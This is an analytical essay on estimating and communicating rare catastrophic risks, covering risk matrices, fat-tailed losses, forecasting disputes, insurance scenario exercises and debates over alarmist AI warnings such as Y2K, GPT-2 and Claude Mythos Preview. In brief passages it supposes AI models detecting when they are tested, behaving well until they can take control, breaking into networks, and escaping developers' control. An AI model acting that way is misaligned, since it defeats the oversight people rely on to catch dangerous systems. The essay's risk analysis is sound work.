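The accident gets more than twice the catastrophe's score, although the catastrophe has 10,000 times as many expected deaths. One reason is that the highest severity score covers every harm above a threshold. If that threshold is 1,000 deaths, a harm that would kill a billion people gets the same severity score as one that would kill 1,000. The scores are also ranks, so they don't measure how much worse one harm is than another. A severity of 5 is less than twice a severity of 3, but here it represents 100 million times as many deaths.

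The assessor could avoid both problems by counting powers of ten and adding them. The accident would score −1 + 1 = 0 and the catastrophe −5 + 9 = 4. The difference of 4 correctly gives a factor of 10⁴, or 10,000.

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows mathematically that typical risk matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example fewer than 10%. They can also give identical ratings to very different risks, and two people can give the same risk opposite ratings. When more frequent harms tend to be milder, as is common, a matrix can be "worse than useless" because its rankings may be less accurate than random guesses.

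Suppose a risk matrix scores likelihood and severity from 0 to 1 and counts anything above 0.5 as high. It rates a harm as medium if one of the two values is high and low if neither is. Suppose also that the two values add up to 0.75 for every harm. A harm with a likelihood of 0.35 and a severity of 0.4 is rated low, and its risk is 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.14. A harm with a likelihood of 0.05 and a severity of 0.7 is rated medium, but its risk is only 0.035. Every harm rated medium has a lower risk than every harm rated low, so a manager would do better choosing priorities at random than following the matrix.

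In this example the matrix rates the severe harm too high. Cox's result therefore shows that matrices are unreliable for comparing rare severe harms with common mild ones, not that they always underrate the severe ones. They underrate severe harms mainly when the top level of the severity scale is set too low.

*Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) tested the criticism of risk matrices on 12 kinds of infection from blood transfusions. The matrix gave the same low rating to risks that differed a thousandfold. But the real data contained no clear case of a smaller risk getting a higher rating than a larger one. That error appeared only when the researchers added invented infections that fitted the same pattern. They concluded that organisations should let a matrix inform their decisions but not drive them.

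*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) recommends replacing ordinal scores with ranges and probability distributions. This would fix the arithmetic, but someone would still have to supply the probabilities. The paper's criticism of risk matrices applies only partly to AI companies, because most base decisions on capability thresholds instead.

### Fat tails and the dismal theorem

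Even with proper numbers, an analyst can underestimate rare severe harms by leaving out the largest ones. The worst earthquake or war can be thousands of times as destructive as a typical one, whereas no adult is even ten times as tall as the average. A probability distribution has a fat tail if extreme outcomes become rarer only slowly as they get larger. *Addressing Catastrophic Risks* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2012) notes that catastrophes tend to follow such distributions.

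Suppose that every year there is a 1 in 10 chance of a $1 billion loss, a 1 in 100 chance of a $10 billion loss and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $100 billion loss. Each adds $100 million to the expected yearly loss. A century of records has about a 90% chance of containing no $100 billion loss, so an analyst who relied on those records would probably miss a third of the expected loss. If the pattern continued to $1 trillion and beyond, the analyst would miss even more.

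In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that when people have to learn the shape of a distribution from limited data, their uncertainty about it fattens the tail of their predictions. His dismal theorem holds that, under certain conditions, this makes the expected loss infinite, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis can't be used.

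The expected loss from a series of worse and worse disasters can be infinite if the harm grows faster than the probability falls. For example, each disaster might leave society with half as much to live on as the one before. If each is also four times as harmful as the last but a third as likely, it adds 4/3 as much to the expected loss, and the total grows without limit. If each is instead a fifth as likely as the last, it adds only 4/5 as much, and the total is finite.

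William Nordhaus, another economist of climate change, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus, 2009) that the theorem's conditions are limited and leave out many uncertain situations. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, gives a simplified version in which α measures how sharply welfare falls as people get poorer, and k measures how quickly extreme poverty becomes less likely. The expected loss is finite if

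α < k + 2.

It is finite when α = 2.5 and k = 1.5, but infinite when α = 3.5 and k = 1. A fat tail alone therefore doesn't make it infinite, because the result also depends on how bad people consider extreme poverty to be.

Nordhaus objects that Weitzman's theorem treats losing everything as infinitely bad. On its assumptions, society should pay $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 10 to the power of −1,000,000, which no real society would do. Nordhaus also found that the tails in two databases of past economic disasters weren't fat enough for the theorem to apply.

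This is a convincing reply to the claim that the expected loss is infinite, but Nordhaus agrees that extreme outcomes can still have a large effect on a decision. He suggests a test. A city planning for earthquakes could work out the best building rules for a once-in-a-century earthquake, then for a once-in-a-thousand-years earthquake, and so on. The city can ignore the rarer earthquakes if the best rules hardly change, but not if they change a lot before settling.

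An AI developer could run the same test on its safeguards. It should also ask whether each safeguard would make the worst outcomes less likely or less severe. Nordhaus notes that if no policy could prevent the worst asteroid impacts, those impacts should not affect the choice of policy. Similarly, the possibility that a model will escape human control does not strengthen the case for a filter on biology questions, which would not prevent that.

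### Errors in the argument for safety

A very low risk estimate can also be wrong because the argument behind it contains a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is the probability if the report's argument is sound. The overall probability is

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed).

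Suppose the report's argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The case where the argument is sound adds about one in a billion to the total probability of catastrophe, and the case where it is flawed adds one in a million. The total is therefore just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion. Lowering that figure to one in a trillion would hardly change the total.

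An error rate of 1 in 1,000 is fairly generous to scientists, since Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. Ord and colleagues advise checking a report's theory, model and calculations separately, since any of them can fail. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

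Their main case was the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva, which some people feared could create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, but nobody can be that sure of an argument. Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung* reports that when Ord presented the analysis, Mangano objected that the 1 in 1,000 figure could be applied "to everything". Ord replied that it matters only when the stakes are existential. An extra one-in-a-million chance of a house fire isn't worth discussing, but the same chance of a billion deaths means 1,000 expected deaths.

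Mangano's objection still has some force, because the result depends on the second figure of 1 in 1,000, the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. That probability could be almost zero, and Ord and colleagues admit that it is very hard to estimate. Their method is much more useful for showing when an estimate is too precise to believe than for producing a better one.

For AI, the chance that the argument behind a risk estimate is flawed is probably far higher than 1 in 1,000. Anthropic substantially revised its first explanation of its 2026 incidents after studying the same logs in more detail. As an invented example, suppose a developer estimates a model's yearly risk of catastrophe at 1 in 10 million, but there is a 2% chance that the estimate is wrong and the risk is 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then about 1 in 50,000, or 200 times the developer's estimate.

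A second argument helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first argument's errors. If each has a 2% chance of being flawed, both fail only 0.04% of the time, and the overall risk falls to about 1 in 2 million. But developers may find it hard to make the arguments independent. If a model can detect when it is being tested, a hundred different tests could all be wrong for the same reason.

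### The tragedy of the uncommons

The third premise is about people rather than calculations. In the familiar "tragedy of the commons", fishermen who share a lake each take too many fish until there are none left. Societies can learn to prevent this because it happens often. Wiener (2016), in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, describes a different problem, in which people mismanage rare catastrophes because they have so little experience of them. He identifies three causes:

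- People judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall an example. If it has never happened, they have nothing to recall. Wiener calls this the unavailability heuristic.
- Concern doesn't grow in proportion to the number of victims. A million deaths don't feel a thousand times as bad as a thousand deaths. Wiener calls this mass numbing.
- The threat of punishment is too weak, since a large enough catastrophe could leave nobody able to sue or prosecute. Wiener calls this underdeterrence.

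The public often worries more than experts about dangers that have been in the news, but Wiener argues that experts worry more than the public about rare catastrophes.

Other biases also lead people to neglect rare, severe harms. The New Republic's *Worst-Case Scenarios* describes how people who hate thinking about a disaster may dismiss it, and how their complacency can spread through a group.

Elections may also give politicians more reason to fund disaster relief than preparation. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared American election results with spending on natural disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparing for one, although the researchers estimate that $1 of preparation prevents about $15 of future damage.

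Later research disputes part of this. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a 2022 study which found that voters support preparation more than legislators think. Governments could still neglect preparation if legislators underestimate this support, but correcting that belief would be much easier than changing what voters want. Both studies are about floods and storms, which people have at least seen.

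The claim that people are neglecting AI catastrophes is much harder to defend in late 2026. Ferguson (2026), in *AIpocalypse Now*, wrote in September that "everyone is now talking about AI", and he thinks that so much attention makes rational decisions less likely. In April, the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve met leading banks to discuss the dangers of one Anthropic model. But public attention doesn't guarantee preparation. A government can hold meetings about AI and still have no plan for a model that gets out of its developer's control.

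### Harms that allow no second attempt

Aviation became very safe partly because investigators studied each crash and engineers fixed the causes. Nobody could learn from human extinction in this way. Wiener thinks this inability to learn from experience, rather than uncertainty, is the best argument for taking precautions early. Uncertainty alone is a weaker reason, because a city that is very uncertain about next year's traffic can still adjust as traffic changes.

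No one could learn from human extinction after it happened, but smaller incidents can teach people about larger ones. If minor incidents are 100 times as frequent as catastrophes and the two happen independently, the chance that a catastrophe comes first is 1 in 101, or about 1%. The Hugging Face incident was a smaller incident that served as a warning.

This reasoning works only if the minor incidents have the same causes as the catastrophe and people act on the warnings. Developers can learn about reckless models from those that break into networks during tests, but they may learn very little about a model that behaves well until it has an opportunity to take control. Warnings are also easy to ignore. Price describes how engineers warned of a problem with the Challenger's seals six months before the launch and argued for hours the day before it that the weather was too cold, but managers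 overruled them. More recently, OpenAI missed warning signs before the Hugging Face incident.

### Pascal's mugging

Price concludes from these problems that the worse a possible harm is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. Critics reply that this rule could justify almost anything. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated the problem with a story called Pascal's mugging, in which an unarmed mugger asks for a man's wallet and promises him an enormous reward tomorrow. The man doesn't believe him, but the mugger keeps raising the offer until even a tiny chance that he is telling the truth seems enough to justify handing over the wallet.

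The same trick works with threats. Suppose a stranger demands $100 and says that otherwise he will use magic to kill a quadrillion people on other planets. If there is a one in a trillion chance that he is telling the truth, refusing causes 1,000 expected deaths. If the person being asked for money lowers the probability to one in a quintillion, the stranger can bring the expected deaths back to 1,000 by making the threat a million times as large.

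One answer is to assign lower probabilities to larger threats, since a stranger can add zeros to a threat without adding evidence. Another is to limit how bad any outcome can be considered. Nordhaus suggests something similar when he treats the loss of all consumption as extremely but not infinitely undesirable. Either answer gives a reason to refuse the mugger, though philosophers disagree about how to justify them.

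Price replies that any practical rule has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern, and that for AI the claimed probabilities are "very far from tiny". A 1% chance of catastrophe justifies spending money on prevention even if the number of victims wouldn't be astronomical. This answers the objection for people who accept such a probability. It doesn't help someone who makes an argument like the mugger's, that even a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction should dominate policy because of all the people who might otherwise live in the future.

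### Disputes over extinction probabilities

Price's reply depends on whether the claimed probabilities are reliable. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can estimate the chance of extinction from AI well enough for governments to use the figure. An insurer can count past car crashes, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from well-tested physics. Forecasters of AI extinction have no past cases and no such theory, so they rely on personal judgement.

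A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't show that their estimates of very small risks are accurate. A common way to score forecasters is to square the difference between the forecast and what happened. If someone gives a 1% chance to an event whose true chance is one in a million, and it doesn't happen, the penalty is only 0.01² = 0.0001. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate tiny risks ten thousandfold and still have an excellent score.

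Estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 differ widely. In a 2022 tournament that Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues described in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), the median was 0.38% among forecasters with strong track records and 3% among AI experts. Months of debate changed few minds. The forecasters had better records on short-range questions and the experts knew more about the technology, but some experts may have entered the field because they were already worried. Both groups answered before the recent advances in AI agents, so neither estimate is a good guide to opinion in December 2026.

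Whether the gap matters depends on the decision. In the invented calculation for Claude Opus 4, safeguards were justified above a 1 in 4,000 chance of catastrophe, and withholding the model was justified above 1 in 100. If someone applied the tournament's figures to a decision with those thresholds, both 0.38% and 3% would justify safeguards, but only 3% would justify withholding the model.

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor don't give probabilities. They argue that policy should aim to reduce uncertainty, and they warn that drastic measures to control superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. That is a good reason not to base a ban on an unreliable estimate like 3%. But low estimates are unreliable too, so they don't justify treating the risk as zero. Price adds that imprecise and contested probabilities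 are normal in risk management, and that people still have to choose, because doing nothing is also a choice.

### The cost of attention

Time and money spent on unlikely disasters can't be spent on other problems. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday" because AI already does harm. Price responds that society should deal with both kinds of risk, since the same institutions will have to govern them. That is reasonable, but a safety team of ten people still has to decide which risks to work on first.

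The team needs to know how much each measure would reduce a risk, as well as how large the risk is. Suppose $10 million could completely prevent the accident in the risk matrix, saving one expected life a year. If the same money lowered the chance of the catastrophe by 1%, it would save 100 expected lives a year, so the catastrophe should come first. But if it lowered that chance by only 1 part in 100,000, it would save 0.1 expected lives a year, and the accident should come first. Wiener also warns about misplaced priorities and about precautions against one catastrophe that increase the risk of another.

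This objection also applies to the ordinary process, because a risk matrix leaves out how well a measure would work. Proving that a risk is huge isn't enough to justify a particular way of spending money on it. Whether public campaigns direct attention to the right measures is a separate dispute.

### Scenarios, expert elicitation and stress tests

Organisations have developed several methods for dangers with little or no history. In a scenario exercise, people work through an imagined event in detail. *Dark Speculation* describes one by RAND, in which teams of researchers played attackers planning a biological attack. Access to a language model made little difference to how workable their plans were. RAND has also run exercises on loss of control and concluded from them that governments had no common framework for responding. An exercise like this can reveal a missing plan without anyone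 estimating how likely the event is, but participants can explore only what they or the organisers think of.

Another method is expert elicitation, in which specialists answer structured questions. Murray and colleagues used it for cyberattacks. Organisers can include questions with known answers to find out which experts tend to be overconfident. This works better for the individual steps of a disaster than for the disaster itself, because nobody can check how well an expert predicts extinction.

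A stress test assumes that a bad event has already happened. Bank regulators, for example, describe a severe recession and calculate whether each bank would have enough capital to survive it. An AI company could assume that someone has stolen its most dangerous model, or that its monitoring has failed, and measure how long staff would take to notice and stop the damage. OpenAI did a similar calculation when it estimated how early its newer monitoring would have caught the Hugging Face attack. A stress test still depends on someone choosing a severe enough event, and a company that designs its own test has a reason to choose one it can survive.

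### Carpenter's proposal for an AI version of terrorism insurance

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) proposed that the US government combine scenarios with insurers' estimates of the damage. They modelled the proposal on the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which Congress created after the attacks of 11 September 2001. If a terrorist attack causes losses above a certain level, the federal government pays most of the excess.

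Every year the Treasury publishes a detailed description of an imagined attack and asks insurers what it would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane full of fuel into data centres in Virginia while others attack a large cloud provider with malware. The Treasury gives the exact location of the crash and assumes that the cloud service is back within 168 hours. Insurers then estimate the losses, including property damage and disability claims, and work out how much they and the government would each pay. Losses from one modelled attack on nuclear plants came to more than $240 billion.

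The Treasury has required all but the smallest insurers to take part in its programme since 2017, and at least 90% respond. Carpenter and colleagues think this participation gives the programme a large advantage over private exercises. The insurance market Lloyd's has studied disaster scenarios for decades, but only 57 firms took part in its 2023 exercises. By one estimate, more than 700 took part in the Treasury's programme in 2017. The Treasury's programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year.

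An AI version would ask insurers about events such as an AI-assisted attack on a power grid. Carpenter and colleagues argue that the written scenarios would be useful even if the damage estimates were poor, because working through a disaster in detail suggests ways to prevent it. Repeating the exercise every year would also build expertise before anyone needed it.

They expect critics to say that AI catastrophes could be global and set off further disasters, making them far harder to model than a bomb in one city. They reply that much of the damage would resemble events insurers already study, and that terrorism also seemed uninsurable in 2001. This is persuasive for a cyberattack or a pandemic, but much less so for a permanent loss of human control, where most of what people would lose is uninsured and there might be no insurers left to pay. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* makes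 a similar distinction. It projects that insurers could offer billions of dollars of cover for AI agents by 2030 if the industry coordinates, but it treats catastrophic risks separately.

Carpenter and colleagues also argue that insurers would discourage exaggerated fears by giving less weight to implausible catastrophes. As they describe it, the terrorism exercise doesn't do this. The Treasury chooses the scenario, and insurers estimate what it would cost but not how likely it is, so the exercise could produce a frightening dollar figure for an almost impossible event. In the *Dark Speculation* proposal, which Carpenter also co-wrote, underwriters do estimate probabilities. An AI version of the exercise would need those estimates to restrain exaggeration, and they would be the hardest part to get right.

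## Whether alarmist advocacy helps or hinders good policy

People disagree about whether loud warnings of AI catastrophe lead governments to make better or worse decisions. One reason people distrust public warnings about AI is that campaigners who overestimate a danger may lose nothing and gain a larger audience, whereas insurers who regularly do so lose business to competitors who price it better. Some of those who distrust the warnings also want strict rules.

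### Warnings, false alarms and alarmism

A warning is a statement that a harm may happen unless somebody acts. A false alarm is a warning of a harm that doesn't happen, even though nobody prevented it. Alarmism is warning that overstates the likelihood, severity or certainty of a harm relative to the speaker's evidence. People can judge alarmism by what the speaker knew at the time, but they have to wait to learn whether a warning was a false alarm.

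Suppose a forecaster says there is a 5% chance that a river will flood a town tonight. Moving people and goods to higher ground costs $1 million and would prevent $50 million of losses if the river floods. The move prevents $2.5 million of losses on average, more than it costs, so the warning is justified even though 19 out of 20 warnings like it will be false alarms. Another forecaster who has the same data but says the town will certainly flood is being alarmist, even if the river then floods.

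People can therefore learn almost nothing about the first forecaster from one dry night, but they can learn more from a long record. If the 5% estimate is right, there is a 36% chance that no flood follows any of 20 such warnings, but only a 0.6% chance that none follows any of 100. After 100 warnings without a flood, people would be right to think the 5% was too high. Nobody can build up a record like that for AI catastrophes. A successful warning also removes the evidence that it was needed, since a town that builds a flood wall in time will stay dry.

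### The Year 2000 computer bug

Programmers in the 1970s and 1980s often stored years as two digits to save space. By the late 1990s many people feared that computers would mistake 2000 for 1900 and that banks, power grids and aircraft would fail. The United States spent about $100 billion on the problem, and Slate gives estimates of $300 billion to $500 billion worldwide. The date passed with only minor trouble, such as late Medicare payments and a fault in a spy satellite system.

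The U.S. Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem concluded in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) that the threat had been real and the spending necessary. In *Y2K*, the economist John Quiggin disagrees about much of the spending. He accepts that large organisations had to repair systems that depended on correct dates, but thinks most others should have waited and fixed faults as they appeared. In 1999 he had predicted that even countries and businesses that did little would be fine, and they mostly were.

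The committee admitted that the lack of trouble abroad was a surprise. It suggested that other countries had done more repairs in the last two months of 1999 than anyone realised, and had learned from those that started earlier. That may be true, but the committee had helped to lead the campaign it was judging.

The warnings about embedded chips, the small processors inside machines such as lifts, are easier to judge. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2% to 3% of these chips would fail. Tests at the end of 1999 pointed to a failure rate of 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. Someone who raised the alarm in 1998 was wrong but had evidence, while someone who repeated the old figure after seeing the new tests was an alarmist.

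### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

Critics of AI warnings often cite GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would withhold the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It released a version 8% of the size in February and larger ones in stages. In November it released the full model, having seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

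OpenAI was worried about abuses such as spam and misleading text and had not claimed that GPT-2 could end civilisation. According to MIT Technology Review, the outside researchers who studied the model during those months helped the company anticipate misuse. The delay did little harm and OpenAI could reverse it, so the decision was a reasonable precaution even if the danger from that model was small.

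The lack of misuse was also weak evidence that the model was harmless, because few people had the full version before November. OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat, and expected misuse to become more likely as models' writing became more reliable.

### Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's warning in April 2026 was much stronger. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, the company announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and limited access to a few major technology companies through Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software first. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser, and warned that the consequences could be severe if such abilities spread.

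Governments responded quickly. Officials in several countries met banks, and by early May the White House was considering rules for releasing new models. But Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that many security professionals were calmer. Isaac Evans, who runs the security firm Semgrep, called the model "a real technical advance" but thought the reaction went beyond what anyone knew about its practical effects. A researcher with early access said AI had already been finding more bugs than people could deal with, and that the hard part was checking and fixing them.

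In June, the research organisation Epoch AI published *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence. It separated two abilities an attacker needs: finding a flaw in software and writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw.

The evidence on exploits supported Anthropic. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview roughly 7 months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead. Some sceptics had thought the two models were equal based on results from an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

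The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and people who spend far more on the search will find more flaws with almost any good tool. The software library curl was a harder test because its maintainers had already searched it with other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and reported four that weren't real. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false positives and was better at judging which flaws were serious.

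In April, Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on careers and global problems, told viewers that Mythos was "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth". He later withdrew that claim in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* The claim went beyond the evidence, because only the best state hackers had ever broken into iPhones remotely, and a model that finds a serious flaw may still be unable to combine enough flaws to get in. Wiblin kept the broader and well-supported claim that AI had become a very big problem for computer security and needed a major response.

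The lack of a visible disaster by June didn't refute the warning. As Wiblin points out, the safeguards may have been working, criminals may have been slow to change their methods, or some break-ins may have gone unnoticed. Anthropic had also kept the model from the people most likely to misuse it, but that restriction could only delay misuse. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reports that the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand (the Five Eyes) issued a call to action that month because they no longer believed anyone could keep such abilities from attackers.

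### The case against alarm

Critics of loud warnings make four main claims:

1. Talk of catastrophe diverts attention from harms AI already does.
2. Warnings that fail use up the trust that later warnings will need.
3. Frightened voters and politicians produce bad laws.
4. Talk of AI's vast power advertises the companies that build it.

If these claims are right, loud warnings can make policy worse even when the danger is real. Not every critic makes all four claims. Some want AI to develop faster, and others want tougher rules on bias, fraud and surveillance.

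### Attention to present harms

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Price quotes this line and disputes it. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether such narratives make people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people, mostly Americans.

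Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about present harms, five about benefits, or none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines to match the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ only in topic. Participants then rated AI's ability to cause each kind of outcome. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was and how large its impact would be.

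The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Ratings for present harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the 0.12 increase was statistically uncertain. People in the third experiment thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe, regardless of what they had read.

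One result did suggest that reading about catastrophe distracts people from present harms, but it was probably noise. In the second experiment, people who read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and with that many tests, three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed significance. In the larger third experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference that chance could easily explain.

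This is good evidence that a few headlines don't crowd out people's other worries about AI. It is much weaker evidence about governments. A person can take on a new worry without dropping an old one, but a legislature that spends a month on superintelligence has a month less for other bills. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

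*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) assesses the claim that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms. For each supposed distraction, it considers whether such talk caused the distraction and whether the distraction takes anything away from work on present harms. Some critics blame such talk for the boom in AI investment, for example, but the paper argues that ChatGPT more likely caused both the boom and the worry about extinction. It accepts that warnings could distract if they concern only systems that don't exist yet and openly play down current harms.

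### Lost trust

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus fears a "boy-who-cried-wolf situation" when AI really does match human intelligence. He wants more work on AI safety and thinks people who predicted such AI within two or three years have made this harder.

How much trust a failed warning should cost depends on how likely the speaker said the harm was. Suppose a listener thinks a speaker is equally likely to be careful, in which case 20% of the speaker's warnings come true, or an alarmist, in which case 2% do. After ten warnings with no harm, the listener should put the chance that the speaker is careful at

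0.8¹⁰ / (0.8¹⁰ + 0.98¹⁰) ≈ 12%,

down from 50%. But if a careful speaker's warnings come true 1% of the time and an alarmist's 0.1%, ten failures lower the figure only to about 48%. People who warn of unlikely catastrophes therefore deserve to lose very little trust when nothing happens. It also means that listeners have almost no way to find out which of these speakers to believe.

Warnings that give a date are easier to check than those that don't. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025, David Sacks, one of President Trump's AI advisers, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", according to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*. Sriram Krishnan, another Trump adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent human-level AI "effectively proven wrong". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has warned about AI for years, replied that the case "isn't about imminence".

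Russell's reply is fair for those who never gave a date, though nobody can ever show an undated warning to be wrong. The advisers' verdict now looks premature, because within a year models were breaking into real companies' systems during tests and completing software jobs that take a skilled person more than a day. This also weakens the part of Marcus's argument that relies on how unreliable models were in 2025.

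### Fear and bad law

Historians and critics sometimes use the word "technopanic" for public fear of a new technology that is far out of proportion to the danger. In the nineteenth century, some doctors thought the speed and jolting of trains could drive passengers mad. Educated people can be badly wrong about new machines, but this doesn't show whether fear of AI is exaggerated, because other new products, such as asbestos, turned out to be worse than most people feared.

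In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng gives nuclear power as an example of fear leading to bad policy. He argues that exaggerated fears held back nuclear plants, so countries burned more fossil fuel and millions of people died early from air pollution. He thinks exaggerated fears of AI could similarly limit its benefits for many people, and that one badly written state law could hold back development across the country. He also accuses large AI companies of calling AI dangerous in order to block free models that compete with theirs.

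Ng's nuclear example shows that fear can do great harm, but he chose a case in which the fear was excessive, much as critics of industry choose tobacco. California is a closer comparison, and the outcome there has been mild so far. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the bill most closely associated with fears of catastrophe, and the law he signed a year later mainly requires companies to publish their plans and follow them.

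Fear may also affect people other than lawmakers. After someone threw a petrol bomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the company's head of global affairs blamed inflammatory talk from "doomers". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that a blog in the alleged attacker's name had discussed a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. This doesn't show that the book caused the attack, but people who tell the public that everyone may soon die have a reason to say clearly that violence is wrong and would not help.

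### Free advertising

A company that warns that its product is dangerously powerful also promotes it as powerful. Marcus argues that people who warned of imminent superintelligence gave AI companies free publicity and persuaded the US government that it needed their models. The response to Mythos Preview partly fits this argument. Insurance Journal found that it increased both Anthropic's stature and the perceived threat.

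Alarm about AI has obvious drawbacks as a marketing strategy for AI companies. In September 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* described the companies as in "full panic" about how much the public disliked AI. Fear may lead voters to want the product banned and officials to want control over who gets it.

A company's motive doesn't determine whether its warning is true. Outsiders can ask for claims that they can check later. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it published hashes of the vulnerability reports it was keeping secret until someone fixed the flaws. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and it is practically impossible to write a different document that produces the same code. When the reports come out, anyone can confirm that Anthropic had them in April, and its credibility will suffer if the vulnerabilities turn out to be trivial.

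### When frightening messages lead to action

For decades, health researchers have studied fear appeals, which are messages that try to change behaviour by frightening people. Their main theory is that a frightened person can deal with either the danger or the fear. People tend to adopt a remedy if the message offers one that seems workable, but otherwise they may calm themselves by dismissing the message. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* cites a meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of many others) in which fear appeals based on this theory improved health behaviour.

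Researchers still disagree about how often fear appeals work. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes one camp that finds they improve attitudes and behaviour, and another that thinks they mostly make people defensive. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* cites a meta-analysis of 93 studies with 21,656 participants, in which messages about the benefits of preventing infection were more persuasive than messages about the losses from not preventing it. This is only indirect evidence about fear, because a message can mention a loss without frightening anyone.

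Fear also seems to change people's attitudes more easily than their behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and in that study, adding a fear appeal did not change how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

Most of this research concerns things a person can do alone, like getting vaccinated. Nobody can prevent an AI catastrophe alone, so if the theory carries over, "AI may kill everyone" should be an ineffective message unless it comes with a specific request. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result. In tests on 1,063 people, extinction was the least effective theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the most effective.

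Trippenbach and colleagues want stricter rules for AI, and they advise campaigners to talk about everyday harms. Ng objects to organisations that survey the public to find whatever message will turn people against AI. His objection has some force even when every message is true. If campaigners worry mainly about extinction but talk mainly about jobs, they may get laws about jobs that do nothing to prevent extinction.

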